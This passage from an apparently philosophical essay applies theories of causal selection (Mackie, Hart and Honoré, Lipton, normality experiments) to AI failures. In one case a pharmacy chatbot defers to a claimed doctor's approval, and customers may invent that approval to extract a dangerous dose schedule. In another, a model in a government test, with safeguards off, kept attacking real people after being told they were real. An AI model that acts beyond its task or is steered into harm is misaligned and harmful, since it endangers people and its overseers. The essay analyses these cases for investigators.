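If the choice of field is arbitrary, as Mackie said, it seems an organisation can choose whatever cause it likes by choosing the field. The pharmacy only has to ask why this request went wrong when other requests to the same service did not. The check was missing for all of them, so it becomes part of the field and is ruled out as the cause before anyone has examined it. Mill could say that Mackie's view is his own in more technical language, with the arbitrary choice moved from the cause to the field.

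People can choose which question to ask, but they can't decide at will what was fixed for that question, because that is partly a matter of record. If the pharmacy asks why overdoses began to appear in March, and it switched the check off in March, the check was not constant over that period. Leaving it in the background would be a mistake. Mackie made a similar point about irrelevant evidence. If someone asks what causes influenza in humans, a proposed cause is not refuted by its failure to produce influenza in rats.

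What counts as fixed also depends on what the answer is for. If the pharmacy wants to know how to prevent another overdose, it has to count the check as something that could have been different, because it can switch the check on. The answer "the customer's message" relies on the wrong causal field for this question, because it treats the check as fixed. It might be a good answer if the pharmacy had asked which kinds of message to test next under its present settings.

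AISI's settings belonged in the background when the question was which models acted outside their task under those conditions, but not when it was why a government test ended with attacks on real people. AISI had chosen the settings, and it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. By its own account, it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It listed open access and the model's persistence among the reasons for the incident, and has since decided that staff must justify internet access each time.

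A setting does not belong in the causal field just because the organisation intended it. Otherwise, an open connection would be a cause if a tester left it open by accident but background if the tester opened it on purpose. Somebody could have decided a deliberate setting differently, which is a reason to consider it as a possible cause whenever the question is about that decision.

Choosing a setting doesn't automatically make it the cause either. The developer also chose how to train the model, and the pharmacy chose which model to buy. Holding a setting fixed also doesn't show that it was harmless. All 122 of AISI's runs had the classifiers off, so they cannot show how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents, but that claim needs evidence from tests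 that vary the safeguards.

On Mackie's theory, the pharmacy and the customer can both be right because they are answering different questions. The pharmacy can cite the customer's message to explain why this request went wrong and others did not, while the customer can cite the missing check to explain why this pharmacy's chatbot was more dangerous than its competitors'. The theory doesn't settle which question an incident report ought to answer.

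## Hart and Honoré on abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré thought that ordinary thinking usually settles which question to ask, because people have a sense of how things normally go and look for what disrupted the normal course. In *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985), they replied to Mill that people's choices of cause vary because a single rule picks out different causes in different circumstances.

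Hart and Honoré's main example is fire. When a fire breaks out in an ordinary factory, people say that a spark from a short-circuit caused it and don't mention the oxygen in the air. Hart and Honoré contrasted this with a fire in a laboratory where staff take special precautions to keep oxygen out. Suppose that the laboratory's equipment also gives off sparks all day. If air leaks in and a fire starts, people will name the oxygen as the cause. Both fires needed a spark and oxygen, and each time people named the condition that was abnormal for that place.

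### Abnormal conditions

Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, finds two main criteria in Hart and Honoré's book. The first is abnormality, a "departure from the normal, ordinary, or reasonably expected course of events". Custom and convention help determine what is normal, so a condition can be abnormal because it is rare or because it departs from accepted practice.

What is normal also varies from place to place. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, gives the example of a hurricane that wrecks a town. People will say the hurricane caused the damage if nobody there has ever seen one, but if hurricanes are common, they will say the cause was the residents' strange failure to strengthen their houses.

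An abnormal condition can be a state or an absence as well as an event. Hart and Honoré were willing to say that an icy road caused an accident, or that a lack of rain caused a crop to fail. They treated omissions the same way. Countless things fail to happen before any accident, and most of these absences are normal. But once drivers routinely switch on their lights at night, an unlit car departs from the ordinary course of events, much as a spark does in a factory. Hart and Honoré called this kind of omission "an abnormal failure of a normal condition".

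The philosopher Kolja Ehrenstein values this approach because it doesn't count absurd omissions as causes, such as the absence of tiny aliens that might have interfered with a cell's chemistry. Baxter (2023), in *Kolja Ehrenstein’s Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences*, objects that scientists often change their minds about what is far-fetched, so a theory of causation shouldn't rule out hypotheses in advance. This is a fair objection to using normality to decide what to investigate, but it matters less for Hart and Honoré, who were choosing among conditions that people already know to be relevant.

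### Deliberate acts

The second criterion is a "free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being", intended to exploit a situation created by something earlier. Such an act can be the cause even when it was natural and likely in the circumstances rather than abnormal.

In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. Just as the flames are dying, B, who is not working with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. B's act, not A's, is the cause of the forest fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would trace the fire back through the breeze to A. Dray says that people trace a series of causes back to an abnormal condition or a voluntary act, and are reluctant to trace it further.

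In the first edition, Hart and Honoré required B to intend the very consequence that follows. They withdrew this as a mistake in the second edition, and required only that B treat the situation as an opportunity for some course of conduct. B's act would therefore displace A's even if B had wanted only a bonfire.

A later coincidence can also stop an act from counting as a cause of the harm that follows. If A knocks B down and a falling tree then kills B, A caused the bruises but not the death. A condition that already existed at the time of the act does not have this effect, however unusual it is. If a driver negligently runs over someone already badly hurt by a falling tree, and the victim dies, the driver is still a cause of the death, even if the victim would have survived the collision without the earlier injury.

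In his later entry on law for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Honoré gave a reason for tracing causes selectively. A student who passes an exam could not have done so without parents, teachers and whoever paid the fees. If they all had as strong a claim to the result as the student, it would not be specially the student's. Honoré thought people need some limit on which causes count to see certain successes and failures as their own.

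### An honest customer and a lying one

In the pharmacy case, the customer wrote the message freely and deliberately, but did not know that the dose was dangerous and was not trying to exploit the model's tendency to defer. The message therefore fails the second criterion. It was hardly abnormal either, since pharmacies can expect customers to repeat what their doctors told them.

Hart and Honoré's first criterion favours the missing check, provided that pharmacies ordinarily run such a check or accepted practice requires one. Its absence is then the failure of a normal condition, like the unlit car. The draw had only a 2% chance, but the sampling software was working as it always does, and a busy service produces such results every day. Deferring is normal for this model, though it may be abnormal compared with other models or with what the developer intended.

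The pharmacy also acted deliberately when it switched the check off, and may have done so after the developer had trained the model. Its decision does not displace the training as the cause under the second criterion, because the pharmacy was not trying to exploit the model's deference and may not have known about it.

Suppose instead that the customer wants a dangerous schedule and invents the doctor's approval to get one. The model, the wording, the sampling draw and the missing check are the same, and all four conditions still pass the but-for test. But the customer has acted freely, deliberately and with full information, so we trace the cause back to the lie and no further. Like A's dying fire, the training and the missing check become part of the situation that the customer exploited.

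English criminal courts have adopted a version of this rule. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) describes *Kennedy (No 2)*, in which a man died after injecting himself with a drug. The House of Lords held that a defendant does not cause another person's voluntary and informed act, and cited Hart and Honoré's book in support.

The liar was hoping for exactly this result, which counts against treating the later draw as a coincidence that displaces the lie as the cause, like the tree that fell on B. A later entry on law in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that somebody who kills with a mechanical trap has killed directly even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, such as a gun with one bullet in six chambers. A determined liar can also keep trying, which an honest customer has no reason to do. If each attempt is independent, sending the message 50 times gives a 64% chance of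 receiving the dangerous schedule at least once.

Hart and Honoré allowed an exception. A later deliberate act does not displace an earlier act as the cause if the earlier act created an opportunity known to be commonly exploited. In one of their cases, a householder goes away and leaves the house in a neighbour's care. The neighbour forgets to lock the door one night, and a thief takes the silver. Although the thief acted freely and knowingly, Hart and Honoré said that the neighbour's omission was the cause of the loss, because the neighbour was there to prevent that kind of harm.

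The pharmacy may be in the neighbour's position. If people often invent medical approval to get answers from chatbots, and the dose check is there partly to catch them, the missing check remains a cause despite the lie. Training likewise remains a cause if the developer knew that users commonly exploit such claims. The lie rules out both training and deployment as causes only if neither company had reason to expect that kind of abuse. An investigator therefore needs evidence of how common such lies are, as well as evidence that this customer was lying.

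### Could a model's choice count as a deliberate act?

Hart and Honoré's second criterion mentions only human beings, and they had no reason in 1959 or 1985 to consider language models. If a model's choice could also count, it might displace the developer's training and the pharmacy's settings as the cause, just as the lie does.

The most obvious analogy treats a model like the trap, as a complicated mechanism. On this view, random sampling doesn't make the model's output a deliberate act, just as leaving some chambers empty doesn't make a revolver's firing deliberate. Criminal law extends the idea to people who are drugged or deceived into doing damage. They can be "innocent agents", and the law then treats whoever drugged or deceived them as having caused the damage directly. The lying customer deceived the model in much the same way, so even if models are agents, the deception would be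 a reason to trace the harm through the model to the customer.

Hart and Honoré's conditions for a voluntary act are also hard for a model to meet. They did not count an act as fully voluntary if the person had a pressing obligation to do it, and a model that follows its operator's instructions might be in a similar position. Honoré's reason for selective tracing, that it protects people's sense of their own successes and failures, fits people better than models, because it is unclear whether a model has a sense of this kind that needs protecting.

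But the fact that training shaped the model can't be enough to disqualify it from acting deliberately, since upbringing shapes people too. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended a rule like Hart and Honoré's, conceded that scientists can study human behaviour as the effect of causes, but he thought the law should still treat a person's will as the starting point when it assigns responsibility.

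Some models' behavior may share part of what makes deliberate acts special. Summers reports that people typically judge intentional actions to be more robust, or stable in Woodward's sense, than unintentional ones. A burglar who finds the door locked, for example, tries the window. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 continued its attack after AISI had repeatedly told it that the targets were real, which seems closer to the burglar's persistence than to a mechanism that fires once. The pharmacy's model showed no such persistence. It usually gave a different answer, and nothing in the case suggests that it was pursuing an overdose.

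The argument for treating a model's choice as deliberate is weak in the pharmacy case and stronger for agents that persist towards a goal. Even if such an agent's choice were deliberate, the developer could still be a cause of the failure. In *Dorset Yacht*, an English case, a government department took young offenders on an outing and they damaged some yachts. The offenders were humans making their own choices, but because their behaviour was predictable, negligence law could still treat the department as a cause of the damage. A developer that could have predicted what its model would do is in much the same position.

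### One rule or many?

Mill could reply that Hart and Honoré have several rules, since they use two criteria, treat coincidences separately, and make exceptions for opportunities that people commonly exploit. But several rules would not make the choice of cause arbitrary, as long as people can state them and say when each applies. The more serious worry is that "normal" is flexible enough to justify any choice of cause.

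Mill's examples show the difficulty of deciding what is normal. The sentinel who left his post fits the theory well, because his absence was a departure from routine. The man who took mercury, went for a walk and caught cold is harder to fit, because people blame the air although the mercury seems more unusual than the walk. Hart and Honoré could answer that for a patient under treatment, the mercury is normal and the walk is the departure. That may be right, but if they choose the standard after hearing which cause people name, their rule explains nothing. To test the rule, someone has to say what is normal before asking people for the cause.

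Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, gives counterexamples that are hard to avoid by redescribing what is normal. Some are causes that are entirely normal, as when the sun warms a rock or an elderly man dies of pneumonia. Other counterexamples are abnormal conditions that pass the but-for test without being causes. Suppose a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had not sped, he would have reached the junction at another time and missed the lorry. Yet people would not call the speeding a cause, because it changed when he arrived without making a crash more likely.

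Lipton's alternative requires a cause to make the effect significantly more likely and to mark a difference between what happened and some contrasting case where the effect did not occur. He uses it to reinterpret one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a famine in India. A peasant names the drought as the cause, while an official of a world food authority names the government's failure to store food. Hart and Honoré said the two have different standards of what is normal, but Lipton thinks they are asking different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than last, and the lack of stored food explains why it came to India rather than to a country with reserves.

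In the pharmacy case all four conditions made the dangerous answer more likely, so Lipton's first requirement doesn't distinguish among them. The selection has to depend on the contrast, much as it depended on the causal field in Mackie's account. Lipton's account is more convincing about normal causes than Hart and Honoré's, but it gives an investigator less guidance because it leaves the choice of contrast open.

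### Is the distinction one of fact?

Hart and Honoré claimed that the distinction between a cause and a mere condition is often a matter of fact, which is partly why they were willing to leave it to juries. Lipton agrees that the distinction isn't arbitrary, but he finds that it depends on three choices made by the person asking. That person chooses a contrast, which circumstances to take as given when judging how likely the effect was, and how broadly to describe the effect. He thinks none of these choices arises when people ask only whether a condition was necessary.

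Dray finds value judgments in both criteria. The food authority blames the government because it expects more of governments than the peasant does. Whether an act was free depends on how much pressure should excuse it, so an act done at gunpoint is involuntary but one done to avoid a frown is not. Dray's historical example is Norman Graebner's account of the war of 1846 between the United States and Mexico. Graebner, a historian, placed the whole cause on the American side, arguing that Mexico could only fight or capitulate and that national honour ruled out capitulation. His conclusion depends on accepting that honour left Mexico no real choice. An investigator would have to make a similar judgment if the lying customer had been in severe distress.

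Hart and Honoré can accept much of this. They conceded that choosing among causes is a less factual matter than applying the but-for test. Once people agree on a contrast, they can still use evidence to show that an answer is wrong. For example, a lack of food reserves cannot explain why one country had a famine and another did not if neither had reserves. Lipton adds that investigators use the same contrasts to discover causes, by comparing a country that has a famine with a similar one that does not. Dray's point is harder to answer in this way, because people who disagree about how much pressure excuses an act may agree on all the evidence.

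### The legal critics

Many legal scholars reject Hart and Honoré's whole approach. They hold that the but-for test, or some refinement of it, settles causation, and that anything further is a policy decision. Jane Stapleton, one of the leading critics, has called judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan".

Honoré's encyclopedia entry gives an example of the critics' alternative. A careless motorist injures a pedestrian, and a hospital then treats the injury wrongly. Hart and Honoré would ask whether the hospital's mistake was abnormal enough to displace the driving as the cause of the further harm, whereas the critics would ask directly whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of bad treatment. In the pharmacy case, the critics would ask who should bear the risk that the model sometimes gives a dangerous answer, rather than whether the missing check was abnormal.

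This has the advantage of making people defend a decision about risk openly. But the contrast between causation and policy is less sharp than the critics suggest. As the later Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, making people answer for what they cause is itself one of the law's policies. Dray discusses Hart and Honoré's example of a New York rule under which somebody who carelessly starts a fire that burns a row of houses is liable for the first neighbouring house but not for the others. The example shows that someone can cause harm without being liable for it, but it doesn't show that policy plays no part in selecting a cause, because the careless act passes the but-for test for every house.

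Court decisions give the critics better evidence. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the formula of a free, deliberate and informed act does not fit many English criminal cases. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover. After months of constant pain and worsening disability, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and doctors carried it out. His request was considered and informed, and nobody forced him to make it, so under the formula she apparently did not cause his death. The Court of Appeal still sent the murder charge to the jury, and told the judge to ask them whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would end his life because of his injuries. The jury did not find that she had caused the death, and convicted her of a lesser offence.

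*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's principle that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. Under this principle, if customers were likely to lie, the pharmacy could not escape responsibility by proving that the customer lied. Hart and Honoré's exception for commonly exploited opportunities leads to the same answer, but Feinberg makes that exception the general rule.

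### What psychology supports

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk, and critics objected that, as lawyers, they may have been describing how lawyers talk. Summers accepts the objection but notes that the critics' counterexamples also rest on intuition. He proposes consulting experiments, in which researchers fix the details of a story in advance and vary one of them. Fixing the details in advance also deals with the worry that someone could choose what counts as normal after hearing the answer.

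He concludes that the two criteria are largely right. For abnormality, he relies on the preference for unusual conditions that Woodward also reports. John McClure and colleagues used the bracken example to test the criterion of deliberate acts. Their participants rated a person who fanned the flames a more important cause than a wind that fanned them, and a person who started the fire a more important cause than lightning. Later studies found that people preferred voluntary causes to physical ones even when both were equally likely to produce the effect. People also readily treat omissions as causes when somebody was supposed to act.

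Summers proposes two changes to the account of abnormality. He says that Hart and Honoré considered only what usually happens, whereas experiments show that breaking a rule also matters, even when most people break it. This may be slightly unfair, since they described some omissions as failures to do what a norm "required". His second change allows for evidence that people sometimes call an act the cause because they already blame the person who did it. Hart and Honoré denied that blame works this way, and Summers thinks it is too early to decide.

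The evidence on deliberate acts is more limited. Experiments tend to support the requirement that the act be informed. Results on whether the person must intend the actual consequence seemed contradictory. When Summers wrote, nobody had tested whether panic, duty or similar pressure makes people less likely to treat an act as the cause.

Summers does not claim that judges follow these principles or that they should, and he leaves it to others to check the decided cases. He thinks that if blame does influence causal judgments, judges have a reason to be wary of common sense, because a witness's likeability or criminal record could affect a finding about causes without the judge noticing. People investigating an AI failure could make the same mistake if they already distrusted the developer.

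## Statistical norms and the choice of comparison class

Hart and Honoré called a condition abnormal if it is unusual or if it breaks with accepted practice. Something can break with accepted practice without being unusual, since most drivers on a road may be breaking the speed limit. A condition departs from a statistical norm if it seldom holds in some comparison class, the set of cases against which someone judges how usual it is. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) gives the example of a sunny winter in Oregon, which is abnormal because winters there tend to be overcast, even though nobody has broken a rule.

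The comparison class matters because a condition can be rare in one class and common in another. Sampling rarely draws a dangerous reply to a given message, but at a busy service it does so on many days.

### Rare causes and common causes

Icard and colleagues ran an experiment on frequency with 480 online workers in the United States. Each person read one version of one of four short stories. In one story, a professor applies to two committees for new computers. The budget committee either "almost always" or "almost never" approves applications, and the professor needs either both approvals or just one. Both committees approve, and she gets the computers. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the budget committee's approval caused this. The researchers excluded 110 people who misremembered the story, almost a quarter of the sample. The average ratings across the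 four stories were:

| | The event was unusual | The event was usual |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome needed both events | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Either event was enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Psychologists call the preference for the rarer event in the first row "abnormal inflation". Icard and colleagues named the reversal in the second row "abnormal deflation". They predicted it from their formula before anyone had looked for it, which is better evidence for the formula than a fit to results already known.

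The same pattern appeared in experiments with animated balls and blockers, which Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard reported in 2020, so it isn't limited to written stories or people's actions. According to Woodward, when both balls had to get through and did, participants overwhelmingly cited the ball that the blockers usually stopped to explain the result. When one ball was enough, they cited the ball that usually got through. Nobody in the animation could be at fault, so blame can't explain these choices. The formula failed when the blockers stopped both balls, but in that case the effect didn't happen, whereas the pharmacy's customer did see the schedule.

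How much people credit one cause also depends on how unlikely the other conditions are. In an earlier experiment by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, a player won a game if a coin landed heads and two dice totaled more than a set number. Participants gave the coin less credit when the dice had to beat 11, which is unlikely, than when they had to beat 2, even though the coin's odds were even both times. The difference disappeared when the player could win with either the coin or the dice.

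### The necessity-sufficiency score

Icard and colleagues derived their formula from a guess about how people think. Someone who wonders whether C caused an effect imagines other ways things could have gone, and imagines C being present more often the more normal it is. If they imagine C absent, they keep everything else as it was and check whether the effect would still have happened. This tests whether C was necessary. If they imagine C present, they let the other conditions vary and check whether the effect follows. This tests whether C is sufficient in a range of circumstances. Averaging over many such imagined cases gives

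score(C) = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Suppose that several conditions are jointly necessary, as in the pharmacy case, and that together they guarantee the effect. Let p be how often C holds. The necessity of C is 1, because the effect would have failed without it. Its sufficiency is the probability that all the other conditions hold, which we can call Q. So

score(C) = (1 − p) × 1 + p × Q = 1 − p + pQ.

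If the conditions are independent, pQ is the product of all their frequencies. Writing P for that product gives

score(C) = 1 − p + P.

P is the same for every condition, so the ranking depends only on p, and the rarest condition always comes first. Icard and colleagues worked this out for two conditions and left larger structures to later research, so using it for four conditions goes beyond what they tested.

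The same formula explains the reversal. If C and another condition both held and either was enough, C was not necessary, because the effect would have happened without it. But C is always sufficient, so its score is (1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p, and the more common condition scores higher. If the customer had claimed that both a doctor and a pharmacist approved the dose, and either claim alone would have changed the model's answer, the claim that customers make more often would score higher.

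Icard and colleagues offered the score as a description of people's judgments, not an account of what causal strength is. They did not directly test whether people imagine cases this way.

### How well the score predicts judgments

"Almost never" is vague, so Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, used exact probabilities. In their story, Joe wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. They set the shares of green and blue balls at ten levels each, from 10% to 100%, which made 100 combinations. They collected 4,964 ratings from 999 people of how strongly they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win.

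If 70% of the balls in the first box are green and 40% in the second are blue, the score for green is 1 − 0.7 + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.58. The average rating for that combination, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.47. Over all 100 combinations, the correlation between scores and average ratings was 0.73. This is a good fit, but a simpler measure, how far drawing green raised the probability of winning above its usual level, did just as well. In a second experiment, where either ball was enough to win, the score had a correlation of 0.64 and fit the ratings clearly better than the alternatives.

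The largest prediction errors came when a draw was certain. When every ball in the first box was green, the trend in the other ratings pointed to an average between 0.41 and 0.44, but the actual figure was 0.27. People apparently rate a condition that always holds lower as a cause than one that is merely common, much as Cheng and Novick found for constant conditions. When every ball in the second box was blue, the rarity of green made no difference to the ratings, unless green was certain too. The score allows for this because, if green is the only condition that varies, Q is 1 and the score for green is 1 whatever its frequency.

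*Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) proposes a rival theory, in which people imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what actually happened, and judge C a cause to the extent that C and the effect are correlated across those alternatives. The two theories make largely the same predictions for simple structures with two conditions, so Quillien and Lucas designed a game for which the predictions differ. A player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two of the urns each have a 10% chance of giving a coloured ball, and the other two each have a 90% chance. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary, and the necessity-sufficiency score favours the likely draws. The 37 participants favoured the unlikely draws, giving them an average rating of 6.45 on a nine-point scale,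 against 5.35 for the likely ones.

People don't always favour the most unlikely draw. In another game, the chances of drawing a coloured ball from the three urns were 5%, 50% and 95%, and the player needed at least two coloured balls to win. When the player drew three, participants rated the 50% urn highest (6.52, against 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn). When the player drew a black ball from the 95% urn and coloured balls from the other two, both coloured balls were necessary to win, and participants rated the 5% urn above the 50% urn (7.65 against 6.36).

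Woodward thinks the results of the three-urn game have a simpler explanation. People may first identify the most likely combination that would have won, which is the 50% and 95% urns if all three succeeded, and then pick the less likely of the two. The dispute matters for services with overlapping safeguards, where a harm may not depend on any single failure. It doesn't affect the ranking in the pharmacy case, because all four conditions were necessary and both theories rank the rarest necessary condition first.

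### Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering

In 2015, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed a theory of causation that doesn't require probabilities. As Morris and colleagues describe it, the theory uses a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations from more to less normal. To decide whether C was a cause, one looks for a situation in which C is absent and the effect would have depended on it. C counts as a cause only if that situation is more normal than what actually happened, and the more normal it is, the more C counts as a cause. By this test, an arsonist's match is a cause of a fire, since a day without arson is more normal than a day with it, but oxygen is not, since air without oxygen would be less normal than what happened.

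The theory leaves open where the normality ordering comes from. Frequencies and rules can both contribute, but somebody has to supply the ordering before the theory gives any answer. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, wanted software to identify causes for learning agents, such as a robot pushing a block across a table. Under the usual definitions, every object in the room counts as a cause of the block's movement, because any of them could have been in the way. A normality ordering would exclude most of them, but Chuck and colleagues considered it impractical to write one by hand for a large environment. With only four conditions, the pharmacy's investigator can easily write one if they know which cases to count.

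### One request or one day

The frequencies in this calculation are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the comparison class. Suppose first that the class consists of single requests to this pharmacy's service. One request in 200 resembles the customer's message, so the message has a frequency of 0.005. The dangerous draw has a frequency of 0.02. The model and the missing check are the same for every request, so each has a frequency of 1. The product P is 0.005 × 0.02 × 1 × 1 = 0.0001.

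Now suppose the comparison class is days of service across comparable models and deployments. Suppose also that 2% of the models are disposed to defer to a reported doctor's approval, and the check is off in 10% of deployments. Each service handles 10,000 requests a day, and each request has a 0.0001 chance of combining such a message with a dangerous draw. The chance that at least one request in a day does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 0.632. P is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.632, or about 0.0013.

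| Condition | Frequency by request | Score by request | Frequency by day | Score by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 0.005 | 0.995 | – | – |
| Draw | 0.02 | 0.980 | – | – |
| Message with dangerous draw | – | – | 0.632 | 0.369 |
| Training | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.981 |
| Missing check | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.901 |

The ranking is reversed. By request, the customer's message and the draw score almost 1, and the two companies' contributions score almost nothing. By day, training comes first, the missing check second and the message with its draw last. Nothing about the conversation has changed. (The scores aren't shares of the harm, either, since the ones for a single request add up to nearly 2.)

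Halpern and Hitchcock's theory gives a similar result if its ordering of situations by normality follows frequency. If the comparison is among requests, a situation without the message or without the draw is more normal than what happened, so both are causes. A situation with another model or a working check is not more normal, so the model and the failed check are not causes. On most days, however, such a message meets a dangerous draw. If the comparison is among days, a day without that combination is therefore less normal than what happened, and the combination is no longer a cause.

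The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. A model without the disposition would not produce the schedule on any draw, so to treat the draw as independent we have to define a dangerous draw as a random number in the 2% range that would lead a deferential model to the schedule. Models and checks may not be independent. A careless pharmacy might choose a worse model and also leave the check off, or a pharmacy that knows its model is too deferential might keep the check on. An investigator with real data should replace the product with the measured rate at which the conditions occur together. The correction would hardly matter in this example, because the order of the scores by day would stay the same even if the check were off for every model with the disposition.

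Treating the message and the draw as one condition is also a choice. A service with 10,000 requests a day receives about 50 messages like the customer's, so at least one is practically certain on any given day. If we scored the two separately by day, the message would get about 0.001 and the draw about 0.37, so the message would fall from first place to last. We also can't work out how people would judge the combination from how they judge its parts. *Plural Causes* (2026) reports that the probabilities of the parts affect judgments about combined causes, but that the causal strengths of the parts don't determine those judgments.

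### Which class suits which question?

How good an explanation is depends partly on what the person asking already knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) adapts an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in which Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she has just been in Rome. Her explanation is good if Bob can work out the rest, such as that it was sunny there, but poor if he already knew about the trip or knows that it rained in Rome all week.

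The questions that separated Mackie's causal fields also call for different comparison classes. An engineer who asks why this conversation went wrong when others did not is comparing single requests. A regulator who asks why this service harmed someone when others did not is comparing days of service across many deployments. If the regulator already knows that customers send such messages every day, hearing that one of them did explains little.

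Unlike a causal field, a comparison class also includes how often the varying conditions hold, which can change the ranking even when the same conditions vary. Suppose a clinic runs the same chatbot, also without the check. It has the same two constant conditions and the same two varying ones as the pharmacy, but half of its requests resemble the customer's message. P is then 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The message scores 0.51 and the draw scores 0.99, so the draw now ranks above the message.

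The choice of comparison class also depends on how the answer will be used. Woodward suggests that the aim is to find the condition it would be best to change. If so, the pharmacy should use its own rates when deciding what to change in its own service. Someone who wants to know whether a lesson carries over to services with different customers and settings should give those rates less weight.

### Should rarity make something the cause?

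A customer at the clinic could write the same message as the pharmacy customer, receive the same dangerous schedule from the same model and suffer the same harm. By the score, the message would still be less of a cause at the clinic, only because other people there had written similar ones. It is hard to see why strangers' messages should affect what caused this customer's harm.

One reply is that frequencies change only which condition people find worth mentioning. This is a fair defence of the score as psychology, but it means that an investigator needs some further reason to follow the score.

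Woodward discusses one possible reason for selecting the rarer condition as the cause. If fires need both dry leaves and a lit match, and dry leaves are nearly always present, then supplying the match is the more effective way to start a fire. Removing either condition would prevent one, so the frequencies don't help someone with that aim choose between them. Defenders of this rationale therefore argue that selecting the rarer condition is better for producing an effect and no worse for preventing it.

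That argument is weak for most investigations of AI failures, which are meant to prevent further failures. Removing any of the four conditions would have stopped this harm, so a score of 0.995 for the message is no reason to work on messages rather than the dose check. The argument works better for testers, who want to produce the failure. Sending the customer's message raises the chance of a dangerous schedule from one in 10,000 to one in 50, which makes the fault much easier to reproduce and study.

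Rarity also depends on how narrowly one describes a condition. One request in 200 may mention a doctor's approval of a double dose, but perhaps only one in a million has this customer's exact wording, and using the narrower description would move the message's score even closer to 1. A narrower description can also make the model seem rarer, because few services run exactly those weights. The but-for test limits this effect. If the model would have given the same answer to a differently worded message that mentioned the doctor, the exact wording was not necessary, and its rarity is irrelevant.

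### When frequency competes with a rule

Statistical norms also seem to have less influence than rules. In the experiment by Icard and colleagues, making an event unusual raised its rating by one point on the seven-point scale when the outcome needed both events. In their companion experiment, breaking a rule raised the rating by more than two points, from 3.37 to 5.61. The two experiments used different stories, so this is only a rough comparison.

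Icard and colleagues describe a study by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby in which the two kinds of norm conflict. An administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and she runs out of pens. Assistants are allowed to take pens but otherwise never do, while professors always take them without permission. If people judged by frequency alone, they would pick the assistant's act as the cause because it is the unusual one. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

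In 2012 Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose suggested, as an explanation, that ordinary statements about what someone caused are closely tied to responsibility. If so, frequency could even affect those statements in the opposite direction to the score. A professor who takes pens every day may seem more responsible for the shortage than one who took a pen once. *Following the FAD* tested several theories, including Halpern and Hitchcock's, against ordinary people's judgments about variations on a simple scenario. The theories failed to match the judgments, and the paper draws on the 2012 view to propose using responsibility to repair Halpern and Hitchcock's theory.

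Frequency may also affect judgments by suggesting what the people involved knew. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado call this an often neglected factor and control for it in their experiments. Quillien and Lucas cite later work by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people judged likely and unlikely events equally causal.

In the pharmacy case, rarity and rules differ most when bad practice is widespread. If nine in ten pharmacies leave the dose check off, the missing check's score, measured by day of service, falls from 0.901 to about 0.11, even though each of those pharmacies may be breaking a rule that requires the check.

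## Prescriptive norms and the question of whose rules count

A rule that requires pharmacies to run a dose check is a prescriptive norm, a standard of what ought to happen. The best-known evidence that such norms affect which cause people choose comes from the original pen story, in Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). In a philosophy department, assistants and professors both usually take pens, but only the assistants are allowed to, and the receptionist has repeatedly emailed the professors to remind them. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

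Each participant saw one statement, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, and rated it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Both acts were typical, so frequency can't easily explain the gap. Participants who rated the assistant tended to disagree that the assistant caused the problem, even though nobody had to choose between the two people.

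### Three kinds of norm

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that statistical norms, moral norms and norms of proper functioning all affect causal judgments. Norms of proper functioning concern how a machine, an organism or one of its parts is supposed to work. An institution's rules can resemble these or moral norms. Hitchcock and Knobe think it is wrong for Professor Smith to take a pen, because the department's policy against it is reasonable. But they also imagine a company whose rich, corrupt owners make dolls that most families can't afford. An employee who breaks its efficiency rules may do nothing wrong, although the company runs less well.

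According to Hitchcock and Knobe, people combine these considerations into one overall sense of how normal something is. When an event is abnormal, people imagine something more normal in its place, a comparison that Halpern and Hitchcock later built into their theory. They seldom imagine something abnormal in place of a normal event. In the pen story, people therefore think of the professor obeying the rule, but not of the assistant leaving the pens alone.

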